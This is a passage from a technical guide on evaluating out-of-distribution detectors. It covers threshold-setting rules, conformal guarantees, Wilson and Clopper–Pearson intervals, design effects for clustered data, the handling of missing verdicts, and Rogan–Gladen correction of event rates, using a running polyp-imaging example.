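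The same thing happens when developers tune a detector's settings on the OOD images that they later use for testing. Suppose they try 20 settings, each with a true TPR of 0.80, on 200 positives. If the errors are independent across settings, the best setting will appear to have a TPR of about 0.85. In practice, the errors often overlap, which reduces this effect. But tuning also adapts the detector to one kind of shift, and that advantage disappears when the shift is of a different kind.

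Zhang and colleagues criticise several earlier papers for choosing settings on test data. Their benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test data. This prevents direct leakage, but the tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets, so the results on Textures and iNaturalist are better evidence of how a tuned detector handles an unfamiliar source.

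However developers split the data, they should put all images from one patient or one video in the same set. Otherwise they will measure the detector on near-copies of the images they used to fit it.

### Rules for setting the threshold

**Fix the TNR.** The developers decide what share of false alarms they can tolerate, say 5%, and set the threshold from negatives alone. All the positives remain available for measuring TPR, which is a real benefit when there are only 200. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, gives an exact version of this rule. With n negatives and a tolerated false alarm rate α:

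1. Sort the scores of the n negatives from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
3. Use the k-th score as the threshold, and flag any case with a higher score.

A new negative then has a probability of at most α of being flagged, for any detector and any distribution of scores. With 1,000 negatives and α = 0.05, k is 951. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top 50, so the probability is 50 / 1,001, just under 5%. The rule needs at least 19 negatives at this α, and at least 999 for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

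The guarantee requires the new negative to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally probable. A camera that has started to blur breaks this condition. Setting the threshold on 1,000 frames from five procedures also breaks it, because frames from the same procedure resemble one another more than they resemble the next patient's. A rise in the event rate alone doesn't break it, since the condition concerns only negatives.

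The 5% is also an average over all the sets of negatives the developers might have drawn. With 1,000 negatives, the true TNR of the threshold they set will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

Extra steps can invalidate the guarantee. De la Jara and colleagues rank each of three scores against calibration images, then combine them. They note the similarity to conformal methods but claim no finite-sample guarantee, because the scores are dependent and share calibration data. Developers could restore the guarantee by treating the combination as a single score and setting its threshold on fresh negatives.

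If missing an event would be very harmful, the developers may prefer to **fix the TPR** by choosing the threshold that catches 95% of the validation positives and accepting whatever TNR results. The conformal argument also applies here, but only if the positives in deployment are exchangeable with those in validation. That is rarely plausible when the validation positives come from another hospital or were made with a blur filter. If they are easier to detect than the positives in deployment, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss more than 5% of events.

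Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give an example of how much depends on the data behind the threshold. They tested ODIN, an OOD detector, on a network trained on the small everyday images of CIFAR-10. They set one threshold from the negatives alone, and another at the point where the two error rates were equal on CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set that they kept out of the final test. For reference, they also recalculated the equal-error threshold on each test set:

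| Threshold | TNR | TPR, everyday objects | TPR, scenes | TPR, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of negatives pass | 95% | 96% | 89% | 49% |
| Equal errors on CIFAR-100 | 80% | 99.5% | 98% | 83% |
| Equal errors on each test set | 95%, 96%, 81% | 95% | 96% | 81% |

Setting the threshold on difficult positives raised the TPR on house numbers from 49% to 83%, but it also quadrupled the false alarms. The last row in effect describes three different detectors, since each test set has its own threshold. Deploying that combination would require knowing in advance which kind of image is coming.

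**Maximising J** means picking the threshold with the largest TPR + TNR − 1. This requires no costs or event rate, but it isn't neutral, because it gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of TNR. When the event is rare, a point of TNR affects far more cases.

**Minimise expected cost.** The last rule makes the weights explicit. Write C for the extra cost of each kind of error, and r for the event rate:

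expected cost per case = r × (1 − TPR) × C(miss) + (1 − r) × (1 − TNR) × C(false alarm)

Maximising J gives the same threshold only if r × C(miss) equals (1 − r) × C(false alarm). At an event rate of 1%, C(miss) would have to be 99 times C(false alarm).

The illustrative polyp costs are nowhere near that ratio. Take a wrong outline as the event. In the costing by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, a false alarm costs $1,320 more than a correct result without the clinician ($1,955 against $635), and a miss costs $4,830 more than a necessary call ($6,735 against $1,905). For a detector with the rates of the running example:

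| Event rate | Expected extra cost with the detector | Expected extra cost of never flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $108 | $483 |
| 1% | $70 | $48 |

At an event rate of 10%, the detector is clearly worth having. At 1%, flagging nothing would be better than using the detector at this threshold, and a higher threshold might be better than both. But this rule requires an event rate before deployment, when the developers can only guess it. If they later change the threshold because the guess was wrong, they have to measure the true positive and true negative rates again at the new threshold.

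### Why AUROC is not enough

Papers on OOD detection usually report AUROC, which summarises a detector over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. ODIN has an AUROC of 0.90 on house numbers but misses half of them at a TNR of 95%. Similarly, the best AUROC for EVA02-L was 0.84 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 0.83 on another difficult set, IN1k-OOD, but the lowest miss rates at a TNR of 95% were 65% and 48%.

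Researchers use the name "false positive rate at 95% TPR", or FPR@95, for two different measures. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Their threshold therefore depends on the OOD images, so it can change from one OOD set to the next and may not match the one used in deployment.

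Rozumnyi and colleagues count familiar images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images missed when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass. That threshold is the same for every OOD set, but the figure describes the deployed detector only if its developers also choose a TNR of 95%. Anyone who copies a figure into a two-by-two table has to check which images it counts as positives.

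Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using a single threshold for every OOD set, chosen on familiar data or on OOD data kept out of the final test. They also propose a summary measure that penalises detectors whose scores for positives and negatives are close together. Because this measure also covers all thresholds, they advise reporting it alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold.

### Leave-one-shift-out validation

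None of these rules makes up for validation positives that are all of one kind. Developers can at least test how well the detector copes with a kind of shift that they didn't use to build it:

1. Group the positives by kind of shift, such as camera model or hospital. Different strengths of the same blur belong in one group.
2. Divide the negatives into sets for fitting, threshold-setting and measurement.
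3. Put one group of positives aside. Use only the other groups, with the first two sets of negatives, to choose the detector, its settings and its threshold.
4. Freeze everything. Measure TPR on the group put aside and TNR on the third set of negatives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each group has been the one put aside.
6. Report the TPR and TNR of every round, with the number of cases in each.

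Suppose that the 200 positives in the running example come from four unfamiliar cameras, with 50 images each:

| Camera put aside | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49 of 50 | 0.98 |
| B | 48 of 50 | 0.96 |
| C | 47 of 50 | 0.94 |
| D | 36 of 50 | 0.72 |
| All | 180 of 200 | 0.90 |

The mean TPR is 0.90, but no camera has a TPR close to that. If the hospital buys another camera like D, the detector will miss more than a quarter of its positive images, nearly three times as many as it would at a TPR of 0.90. With only four cameras, the developers also know little about how common such cameras are. A few dozen images from a fifth camera would help them predict the TPR on an unfamiliar camera more than another thousand from camera A, which would mainly make the estimate for camera A more precise.

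If the developers set the threshold from negatives alone and never use positives to choose between detectors or settings, every round produces the same detector, and the procedure amounts to reporting TPR separately for each group. The procedure makes a difference once positives influence any choice, including the choice of detector, which is easy to overlook. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues check their estimates of TPR across different groups of OOD images, but they use the detector with the highest accuracy on each dataset. For polyp images, the top two of the five candidates had balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.74, so a different set of outside hospitals could easily have changed which detector was chosen. In a strict version of the procedure, the developers would choose the detector again in every round, without looking at the group put aside.

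After the last round, they can set the final threshold using all the groups. The deployed detector may then differ slightly from each one they tested, so the TPRs from the rounds measure how well the whole procedure copes with a new kind of shift and only approximate how well the final detector will.

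## Computing the two rates and their uncertainty

In the running example, the detector flagged 180 of the 200 positives and passed 950 of the 1,000 negatives, so its measured TPR is 0.90 and its measured TNR is 0.95. It could easily have flagged 176 or 185 of another 200 positives collected the same way. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well.

### Intervals for the two rates

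In the standard model, every positive has the same probability of triggering a flag, independently of the others, so the number of flags among n positives follows a binomial distribution. The measured TPR then has a standard error of √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n), which is 0.021 for the 200 positives. The same formula for the negatives gives a standard error of 0.007 for the TNR.

The textbook interval, the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for rates close to 1, which are the rates developers want. If a detector catches 20 of 20 positives, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples with known true rates. With high rates and fewer than 50 cases, the "95%" Wald interval often contained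 the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes less than 60%. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports similar failures in small tests of language models and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from the candidate true rate rather than the measured one. For x flags among n positives, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

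(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x × (n − x) / n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For the running example this is (181.92 ± 8.53) / 203.84, or 0.851 to 0.934.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the true rate at which 180 or more flags would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the true rate at which 180 or fewer flags would have that probability.

| Result | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
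|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 positives flagged | 0.851–0.934 | 0.850–0.938 |
| 950 of 1,000 negatives passed | 0.935–0.962 | 0.935–0.963 |
| 20 of 20 positives flagged | 0.839–1.000 | 0.832–1.000 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage for any true rate, while the Wilson interval only averages about 95%. Wilson is a good default for routine reports. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods for small evaluations and found that Wilson and a Bayesian alternative had the best balance of width and coverage. Clopper–Pearson is safer when a decision depends on one end of the interval, for example when a regulator requires a minimum TPR.

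Youden's index (J) needs an interval too, because the interval for an estimated event rate depends on it. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives about 0.80 to 0.89 for the measured J of 0.85. About 90% of the variance in J comes from the 200 positives, so collecting more negatives would hardly narrow the interval.

All of these intervals cover only sampling error, which is how much the measured rates would vary between samples from the same source. They don't account for changes in the data.

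### How many cases a claim needs

Anglin calculates how many cases are needed for a 95% interval of a given width, using a close relative of the Wilson interval:

| Expected rate | Within 5 points either way | Within 2.5 points either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Only positive cases count towards the TPR, so at an event rate of 1%, finding 562 positives would require labelling about 56,000 images.

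Often the developers only need to support a minimum, such as "TPR is at least 95%". The smallest test that can do this is one without any misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n positives is (1 − m)^n. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses among 59 positives, the bound is 4.95%, which supports the claim at one-sided 95% confidence. With 58 positives, the bound is 5.03%, which is too high to support it.

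The same calculation works for any event that a test fails to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests that try to make a language model produce harmful output. Supporting a harm rate below 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For a detector, 299 negatives without a false alarm would support a TNR of at least 99%.

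A test that allows no misses needs only 59 positives, but a good detector will often fail it. If the true TPR is 0.98, the chance of catching all 59 is only 30%. Developers can instead plan a larger test that allows a few misses. At most one miss in 93 positives supports the same claim, as does at most two in 124. The running example, with 20 misses in 200 positives, supports a minimum TPR of 0.85 but not 0.90.

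The developers have to choose the plan before they see the results. Suppose they test 59 positives and, if they find one miss, add 34 more to try to meet the 93-case rule. A detector whose true TPR is exactly 0.95 would pass at one of the two stages 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Showing that one detector is better than another usually takes much more data than showing that one is good enough. Kaur calculates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 cases for each version. The same calculation applies to showing that an update has halved the false alarm rate, although running both versions on the same negatives can reduce the number of cases needed.

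### Predicting test results from a few positives

In manufacturing, faults can be so rare that developers have only a handful of positives. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) simulated this situation in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. They generated healthy and faulty products with either two or ten measured features, and trained 14 detectors on data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 products, of which 0.5% were faulty. The smallest sets contained five faulty products.

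Each detector's performance was estimated by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing. The detector was then retrained on all the data and tested on about 41,000 new products, half of them faulty.

If developers picked the detector with the highest validation AUROC, the test AUROC usually turned out lower. The table gives the range that contained 95% of the differences, in percentage points:

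| Training products | Faults | Test minus validation, two features | Test minus validation, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | −47.6 to +1.6 | −13.1 to +1.5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | −12.6 to +1.5 | −9.4 to +2.4 |
| 5,000 | 25 | −5.2 to +1.5 | −4.1 to +1.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | −3.7 to +1.3 | −2.2 to +2.1 |

Much of this drop comes from choosing the detector that scored best in validation. For a single nearest-neighbour detector with two features and five faults, the range was −2.6 to +6.7 points, so its validation result was about as likely to be too low as too high. Complex methods were especially likely to score best in validation and then do worse on the test data.

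The false negative rate (one minus TPR) was much less predictable than AUROC. Wheat and colleagues advise caution with validation figures for it, and the small number of faults explains why. With five faults, each validation part contains one, which the detector either catches or misses, so a simple count can only give a false negative rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. AUROC can change in much smaller steps because it compares each fault's score with the scores of all the healthy products in the same part.

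Unlike AUROC, the false negative rate also depends on a single threshold. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, but each validation part had only about 199 healthy products, so the two highest healthy scores largely determined the threshold. One unusual healthy product could raise the threshold enough that the detector would miss a defective product it had previously caught.

The training and test products came from the same simulated distribution, so these errors arose without any distribution shift. The predictions could easily be worse on real faults.

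### When cases are not independent

The binomial model fails when cases come in groups with similar verdicts, such as neighbouring video frames. In the extreme case, 200 copies of one frame amount to a single observation. Images from one patient or hospital are less alike, but they still share anatomy, equipment or staff.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

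design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between groups. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. The interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of the design effect.

The 200 positives in the running example come from four cameras, with 50 images each and TPRs of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.72. An analysis of variance on these results gives ρ = 0.139. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.139 = 7.8, and the effective sample size is 200 / 7.8, or about 26.

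Even an effective sample size of 26 is too high, because four cameras are too few to estimate reliably how much cameras differ. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 / t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With four cameras, t is 3.18, which reduces the effective sample size to about 10 cases.

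| Assumption | Cases counted | 95% Wilson interval for TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is independent | 200 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Images from one camera are correlated | 26 | 0.73–0.97 |
| The same, corrected for having only four cameras | 10 | 0.59–0.98 |

The last interval is the right one for a claim about unfamiliar cameras in general. If the hospital will use only these four cameras, in equal shares, differences between cameras add no uncertainty and the first interval is about right. Anglin draws the same distinction for text classifiers, depending on whether they will be used on text by new authors.

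The size of the design effect varies a lot in practice:

- **Repeated prompts.** *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people in their answers, ran each prompt about 20 times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.
- **Repeated measurements of patients.** *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* recalculated its intervals with patients as the groups. They became wider by a median factor of 1.47 to 1.68, depending on the data set. For one complication, all 21 positive sequences came from four patients, and the interval for AUROC ran from 0.43 to 0.99.
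- **Dental X-rays.** *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* also grouped its cases by patient. One model had a sensitivity of 83.1% on 438 positives, with an interval of 79.5% to 86.5%. The binomial formula gives almost the same width, so grouping made hardly any difference here.

Dependence can be much stronger when a detector is a program written for one task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that language models write to check whether an AI agent has solved a task correctly. Its positives are valid solutions, so its TPR corresponds to the TNR of a detector that flags invalid ones. In one test of GPT-6-astra, 123 of the model's 222 programs accepted every valid solution to their task, 76 accepted none and 23 accepted some but not all. The benchmark's 1,566 positives therefore give little more information about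 this rate than 222 independent cases would. Yin and colleagues calculate the rates for each task and then average over tasks, so that tasks with many test cases don't dominate the result.

The design effect has to be calculated for the specific rate and threshold in question. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates it separately for correct and incorrect items when a language model judges each item several times. If the two are pooled, a judge that reliably accepts correct items and rejects incorrect ones seems to have highly correlated errors, only because its verdicts differ between the two classes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the threshold also matters. In an experiment with documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations when the threshold was the median score, but 621 when it was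 the 95th percentile.

Counting the wrong unit can hide the grouping altogether. Kaur cites the published model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, which reports harmful answers for 4 of 328 prompts, although the testers sampled five answers per prompt. These figures can be used to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how many answers are harmful, which is what users would experience. Kaur also argues that a hundred attempts count as one trial when an expert adapts each attack to the previous reply.

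### Resampling whole groups

Developers can also estimate the interval by resampling, which avoids having to estimate ρ:

1. Draw groups at random from the validation set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the cases in each drawn group, and calculate the TPR.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

This method, the cluster bootstrap, needs a reasonable number of groups. With the four cameras it gives an interval of 0.78 to 0.97, which is too narrow because no resample can contain a camera worse than D. In Anglin's simulations, which had about 30 texts per person, the intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people. Resampling the texts within each person as well, and adding one artificial person with one success and one failure, brought that figure to about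 95% with 20 people.

The formula-based intervals did equally well in those simulations, as long as they used the correction for the number of groups. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent cases, and recommends modeling the dependence instead. For a detector with few groups, the Wilson interval with Anglin's correction is simpler.

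### Missing verdicts

Detectors sometimes time out, crash or return output that other software can't read. If developers drop these cases, they measure the detector only on the inputs it can handle. Suppose that a slower detector gives these results on the validation set:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 170 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Negatives | 40 | 930 | 30 | 1,000 |

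The rates then depend on what the developers do with the 50 missing verdicts:

| Treatment of missing verdicts | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Count them as flags | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Count them as passes | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Dropping missing verdicts makes the detector look best. Counting them as wrong in both classes works well for comparing detectors, because failing to answer then can't improve a detector's rates. But it doesn't describe any deployed system, since the surrounding software must either let an input through or stop it. Rates for use in deployment should count a missing verdict the way that software handles it. In the polyp specification, for example, a missing verdict counts as a flag.

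Yin and colleagues count missing verdicts as wrong. Their main score is TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent, which is Youden's index in percentage points. Across 19 models it ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. The rule matters a lot for some of them. The programs written by DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 997 of the 1,566 valid solutions, rejected 325 and gave no verdict on 244. That is an acceptance rate of 64% with the missing verdicts in the denominator and 75% without them. (The benchmark's official figure is 65.5%, because it averages over tasks.)

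The benchmark also reports how often a program accepts a deliberate attack, and it counts a missing verdict as not accepting the attack. A program that crashes on every attack would get a perfect score on this measure, so it has to be read together with the TNR.

Missing verdicts are especially harmful if they are more common among positives. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found missing verdicts in reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. Leong asked o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro to rate the safety risk of 50 benign and 50 adversarial prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), none of the models returned a valid score, because they used up the limit on reasoning. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 100, 100 and 99 of the prompts, and the scores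 perfectly separated the benign prompts from the adversarial ones.

Empty replies produced no error message, so the software that read the scores filled in a default. Leong's software treated them as unsafe, so an earlier screening had wrongly suggested that many models rated every prompt as dangerous. At 16 tokens, that default gives a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, and a default of "safe" gives the reverse. Anyone who looked at only one rate could therefore mistake a detector that never answers for a perfect one.

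Between these limits, o3 failed to return a valid score more often for adversarial prompts than for benign ones. It returned a valid score half of the time at 46 tokens for benign prompts, but only at 117 tokens for adversarial ones. At 80 tokens it scored 13% of the adversarial prompts, while the fitted curve for benign prompts was above 99%. Dropping the missing verdicts at that limit would leave a TPR based on about one in eight positives. Leong measured these curves only for o3. The adversarial prompts were also longer and ended in strings of odd characters, so it isn't clear that harmfulness caused the difference.

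### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for advanced AI models and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None gave the information about dependence that a reader would need to calculate an interval. For the running example, a usable report fits in one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | Image from an unfamiliar camera; one image is one case |
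| Versions | The exact polyp model and detector |
| Threshold | The cut-off distance, set on separate negatives before the test |
| Positives | 180 of 200 flagged |
| Negatives | 950 of 1,000 passed |
| Missing verdicts | None; the rule is to count them as flags |
| Sources of positives | Four unfamiliar cameras, 50 images each |
| Source of negatives | Familiar cameras, with the numbers of patients and procedures |
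| TPR | 0.90; 0.85–0.93 for these four cameras, 0.59–0.98 for unfamiliar cameras in general |
| TNR | 0.95; 0.935–0.962 if the images are independent, otherwise an interval grouped by patient |

A second table gives the result for each kind of positive, with Wilson intervals that treat images from the same camera as independent:

| Camera | Flagged | TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 of 50 | 0.98 | 0.90–1.00 |
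| B | 48 of 50 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.99 |
| C | 47 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.84–0.98 |
| D | 36 of 50 | 0.72 | 0.58–0.83 |

The intervals for A, B and C overlap almost completely, so the order of their TPRs could easily be due to chance. The interval for D lies below all three. But if the 50 images from D came from only two or three patients, those patients could be the reason for its low TPR, and the developers would need images from more patients before attributing it to the camera.

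## Using the rates in deployment to estimate event rates and accuracy

Suppose a hospital starts using the polyp system, and the detector flags 135 of the latest 1,000 images. Nobody has labelled these images, so the hospital can't count how many flags are correct. But if the detector still has the TPR of 0.90 and TNR of 0.95 that its developers measured, the hospital can estimate how many of the images are OOD, and from that how often the polyp model is right.

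### From the flag rate to the event rate

The latest 1,000 verdicts are the *window*, and the share of them that are flags, 0.135, is the *flag rate*. Some flags are correct and the others are false alarms, so on average:

flag rate = TPR × event rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − event rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the event rate gives:

flag rate = (1 − TNR) + J × event rate

With no events at all, the flag rate equals the false positive rate. Each extra percentage point of events then raises it by J points. Solving for the event rate:

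event rate = (flag rate − (1 − TNR)) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, it gives:

(0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10

If 100 of the 1,000 images are OOD, the detector should flag 90 of them and 45 of the 900 familiar images, or 135 in total.

Without the correction, the hospital would overestimate the event rate by a third. The flag rate is too high only when false alarms outnumber misses, which happens with these two rates when the event rate is below one third. If 80% of the images were OOD, the detector would flag only 73% of all images.

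The correction fails if J is zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a test equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease gives the same share of positive results at any prevalence, so that share contains no information about prevalence.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

If the flag rate is below the false positive rate, the estimated event rate is negative. With 40 flags in 1,000, for example, the estimate is (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about −0.01. If the flag rate is above the TPR, the estimate exceeds 1.

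Chance alone can make the estimate negative when events are rare. If no images are OOD, the detector raises 50 false alarms per window on average, and the estimate is negative whenever a window has fewer than 50, which happens about half the time. At an event rate of 1%, the estimate is still negative in about 11% of windows. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of about a million data sets with widely varying prevalences and error rates, in which estimates fell outside the possible range in 4% of cases.

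The usual remedy is to report negative estimates as 0 and estimates above 1 as 1. This is fine for a single window, but it biases an average over many windows. In the running example, if the true event rate is zero, replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average to about 0.3%, because only the positive errors remain. It is better to store the original estimates and truncate only the figures shown to people.

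An estimate far outside the range is a warning that the measured rates may be wrong for the new data. Twenty flags in 1,000 images would be 30 fewer than expected even if every image were familiar. Sampling error in the window and in the measured TNR would rarely produce a gap this large. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to apply the correction until somebody has checked the test's accuracy. Their example is an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, which reported uncorrected prevalences. The correction would have given negative prevalences for two age groups.

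### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate depends on three measured quantities, and each adds a term to its variance. Write f for the flag rate, r for the estimated event rate, and n for the number of cases behind each quantity:

variance = [f × (1 − f) / n(window) + (1 − r)² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / n(negatives) + r² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / n(positives)] / J²

| Source of error | Calculation | Result | Share of the variance |
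|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0.135 × 0.865 / 1,000 | 0.000117 | 73% |
| Validation negatives | 0.90² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 | 0.000038 | 24% |
| Validation positives | 0.10² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 | 0.000005 | 3% |

The three results add up to 0.000160. Dividing by J² (0.7225) gives 0.000221, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.015. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.07 to 0.13.

The positives add little to the standard error because an error in TPR affects only the 10% of images that are OOD. But the table treats the 200 positives as independent, and for a claim about unfamiliar cameras in general, they provide only as much information as about 10 independent images. This raises the standard error to 0.018.

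A weak detector makes the estimate much less precise, because the variance is divided by J². If TPR and TNR were both 0.75, making J 0.50, the same numbers of images would give a standard error of 0.039, and an estimate of 0.10 would have an interval of 0.02 to 0.18.

A small validation set can also make the correction almost useless. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. These rates give a corrected prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

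These standard errors are for estimates of the event rate in the whole stream of images that the window came from. If the hospital only wants to know what fraction of these 1,000 images are OOD, the standard error falls from 0.015 to 0.011, because it no longer includes the variation in the number of events from one set of 1,000 images to another.

### A more reliable interval

The simple interval of 1.96 standard errors has the same weakness here as it does for a single rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an adjusted interval that the statisticians Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014:

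1. Add about two flags and two passes to the window (exactly 1.92 of each for a 95% interval).
2. Add one flagged and one unflagged case to the validation positives, and do the same for the negatives.
3. Recalculate the two rates, the event rate and the standard error from these adjusted counts.
4. Shift the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the uncertainty in J, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

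For the running example, this gives an interval of 0.072 to 0.131, compared with 0.071 to 0.129 from the simple formula. The adjustment makes little difference here because there are so many cases. In simulations by Flor and colleagues, this interval and a Bayesian alternative contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time. Four older intervals, three of which treat the measured sensitivity and specificity as exact, contained it much less often.

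Lee and colleagues apply the correction to LLM judges. The "event" is a correct answer, so the event rate is the accuracy of the model being judged. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, which means it accepts 30% of wrong answers. In each run, the judge assessed 1,000 answers, and they estimated its TPR and TNR from 200 labelled answers, half of them correct. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracies between 0 and 1.

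This judge would score a model that gets everything wrong as 30% accurate and a perfect model as 90% accurate. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except when the true accuracy was near 75%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy level. This confirms that the formula works when the judge behaves identically on both sets of answers, which the simulation guaranteed.

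The correction can also add more noise than it removes bias. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two models' responses. They ranked six models by how often an LLM judge preferred their responses, and checked whether the order matched the human ranking:

| Judge | Share of comparisons with human labels for calibration | Correct ranking, uncorrected | Correct ranking, corrected |
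|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so correcting them with a small calibration set made the ranking worse. Correcting them with more labels improved it. Anyone who only needs to know which of several event rates is highest should check that the correction is precise enough to help.

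### Dividing a labelling budget

Developers often have enough money for a fixed number of labels and must decide how many to spend on positives. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for making the interval as narrow as possible:

negatives / positives ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √((1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR))

The first factor increases the share of negatives when flags are rare, since most inputs are then negatives. The second increases the share of whichever class the detector gets wrong more often. In the running example, the rule gives 6.4 × 0.71, or about 4.5 negatives per positive. For 1,200 labels, that means 217 positives and 983 negatives, close to the 200 and 1,000 that the developers collected.

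The rule depends on values that developers don't have at the start. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, with perhaps 10 cases of each class, and using the rough TPR and TNR estimates from it to divide the rest of the budget. In their simulation, this method produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

The rule is designed for detectors with both rates close to 1, whose flag rate is close to the event rate. It is less accurate when most flags are false alarms. At an event rate of 1%, the rule gives the running example about 11 negatives per positive, while minimising the variance directly gives 72. The standard errors differ by only about 3% in an unlimited window, so the approximation does little harm. Following the exact optimum would be worse in practice, because 1,200 labels would then include only 16 positives. Sixteen positives are enough to estimate a rare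 event rate, but far too few for the hospital to estimate how many OOD images the detector misses.

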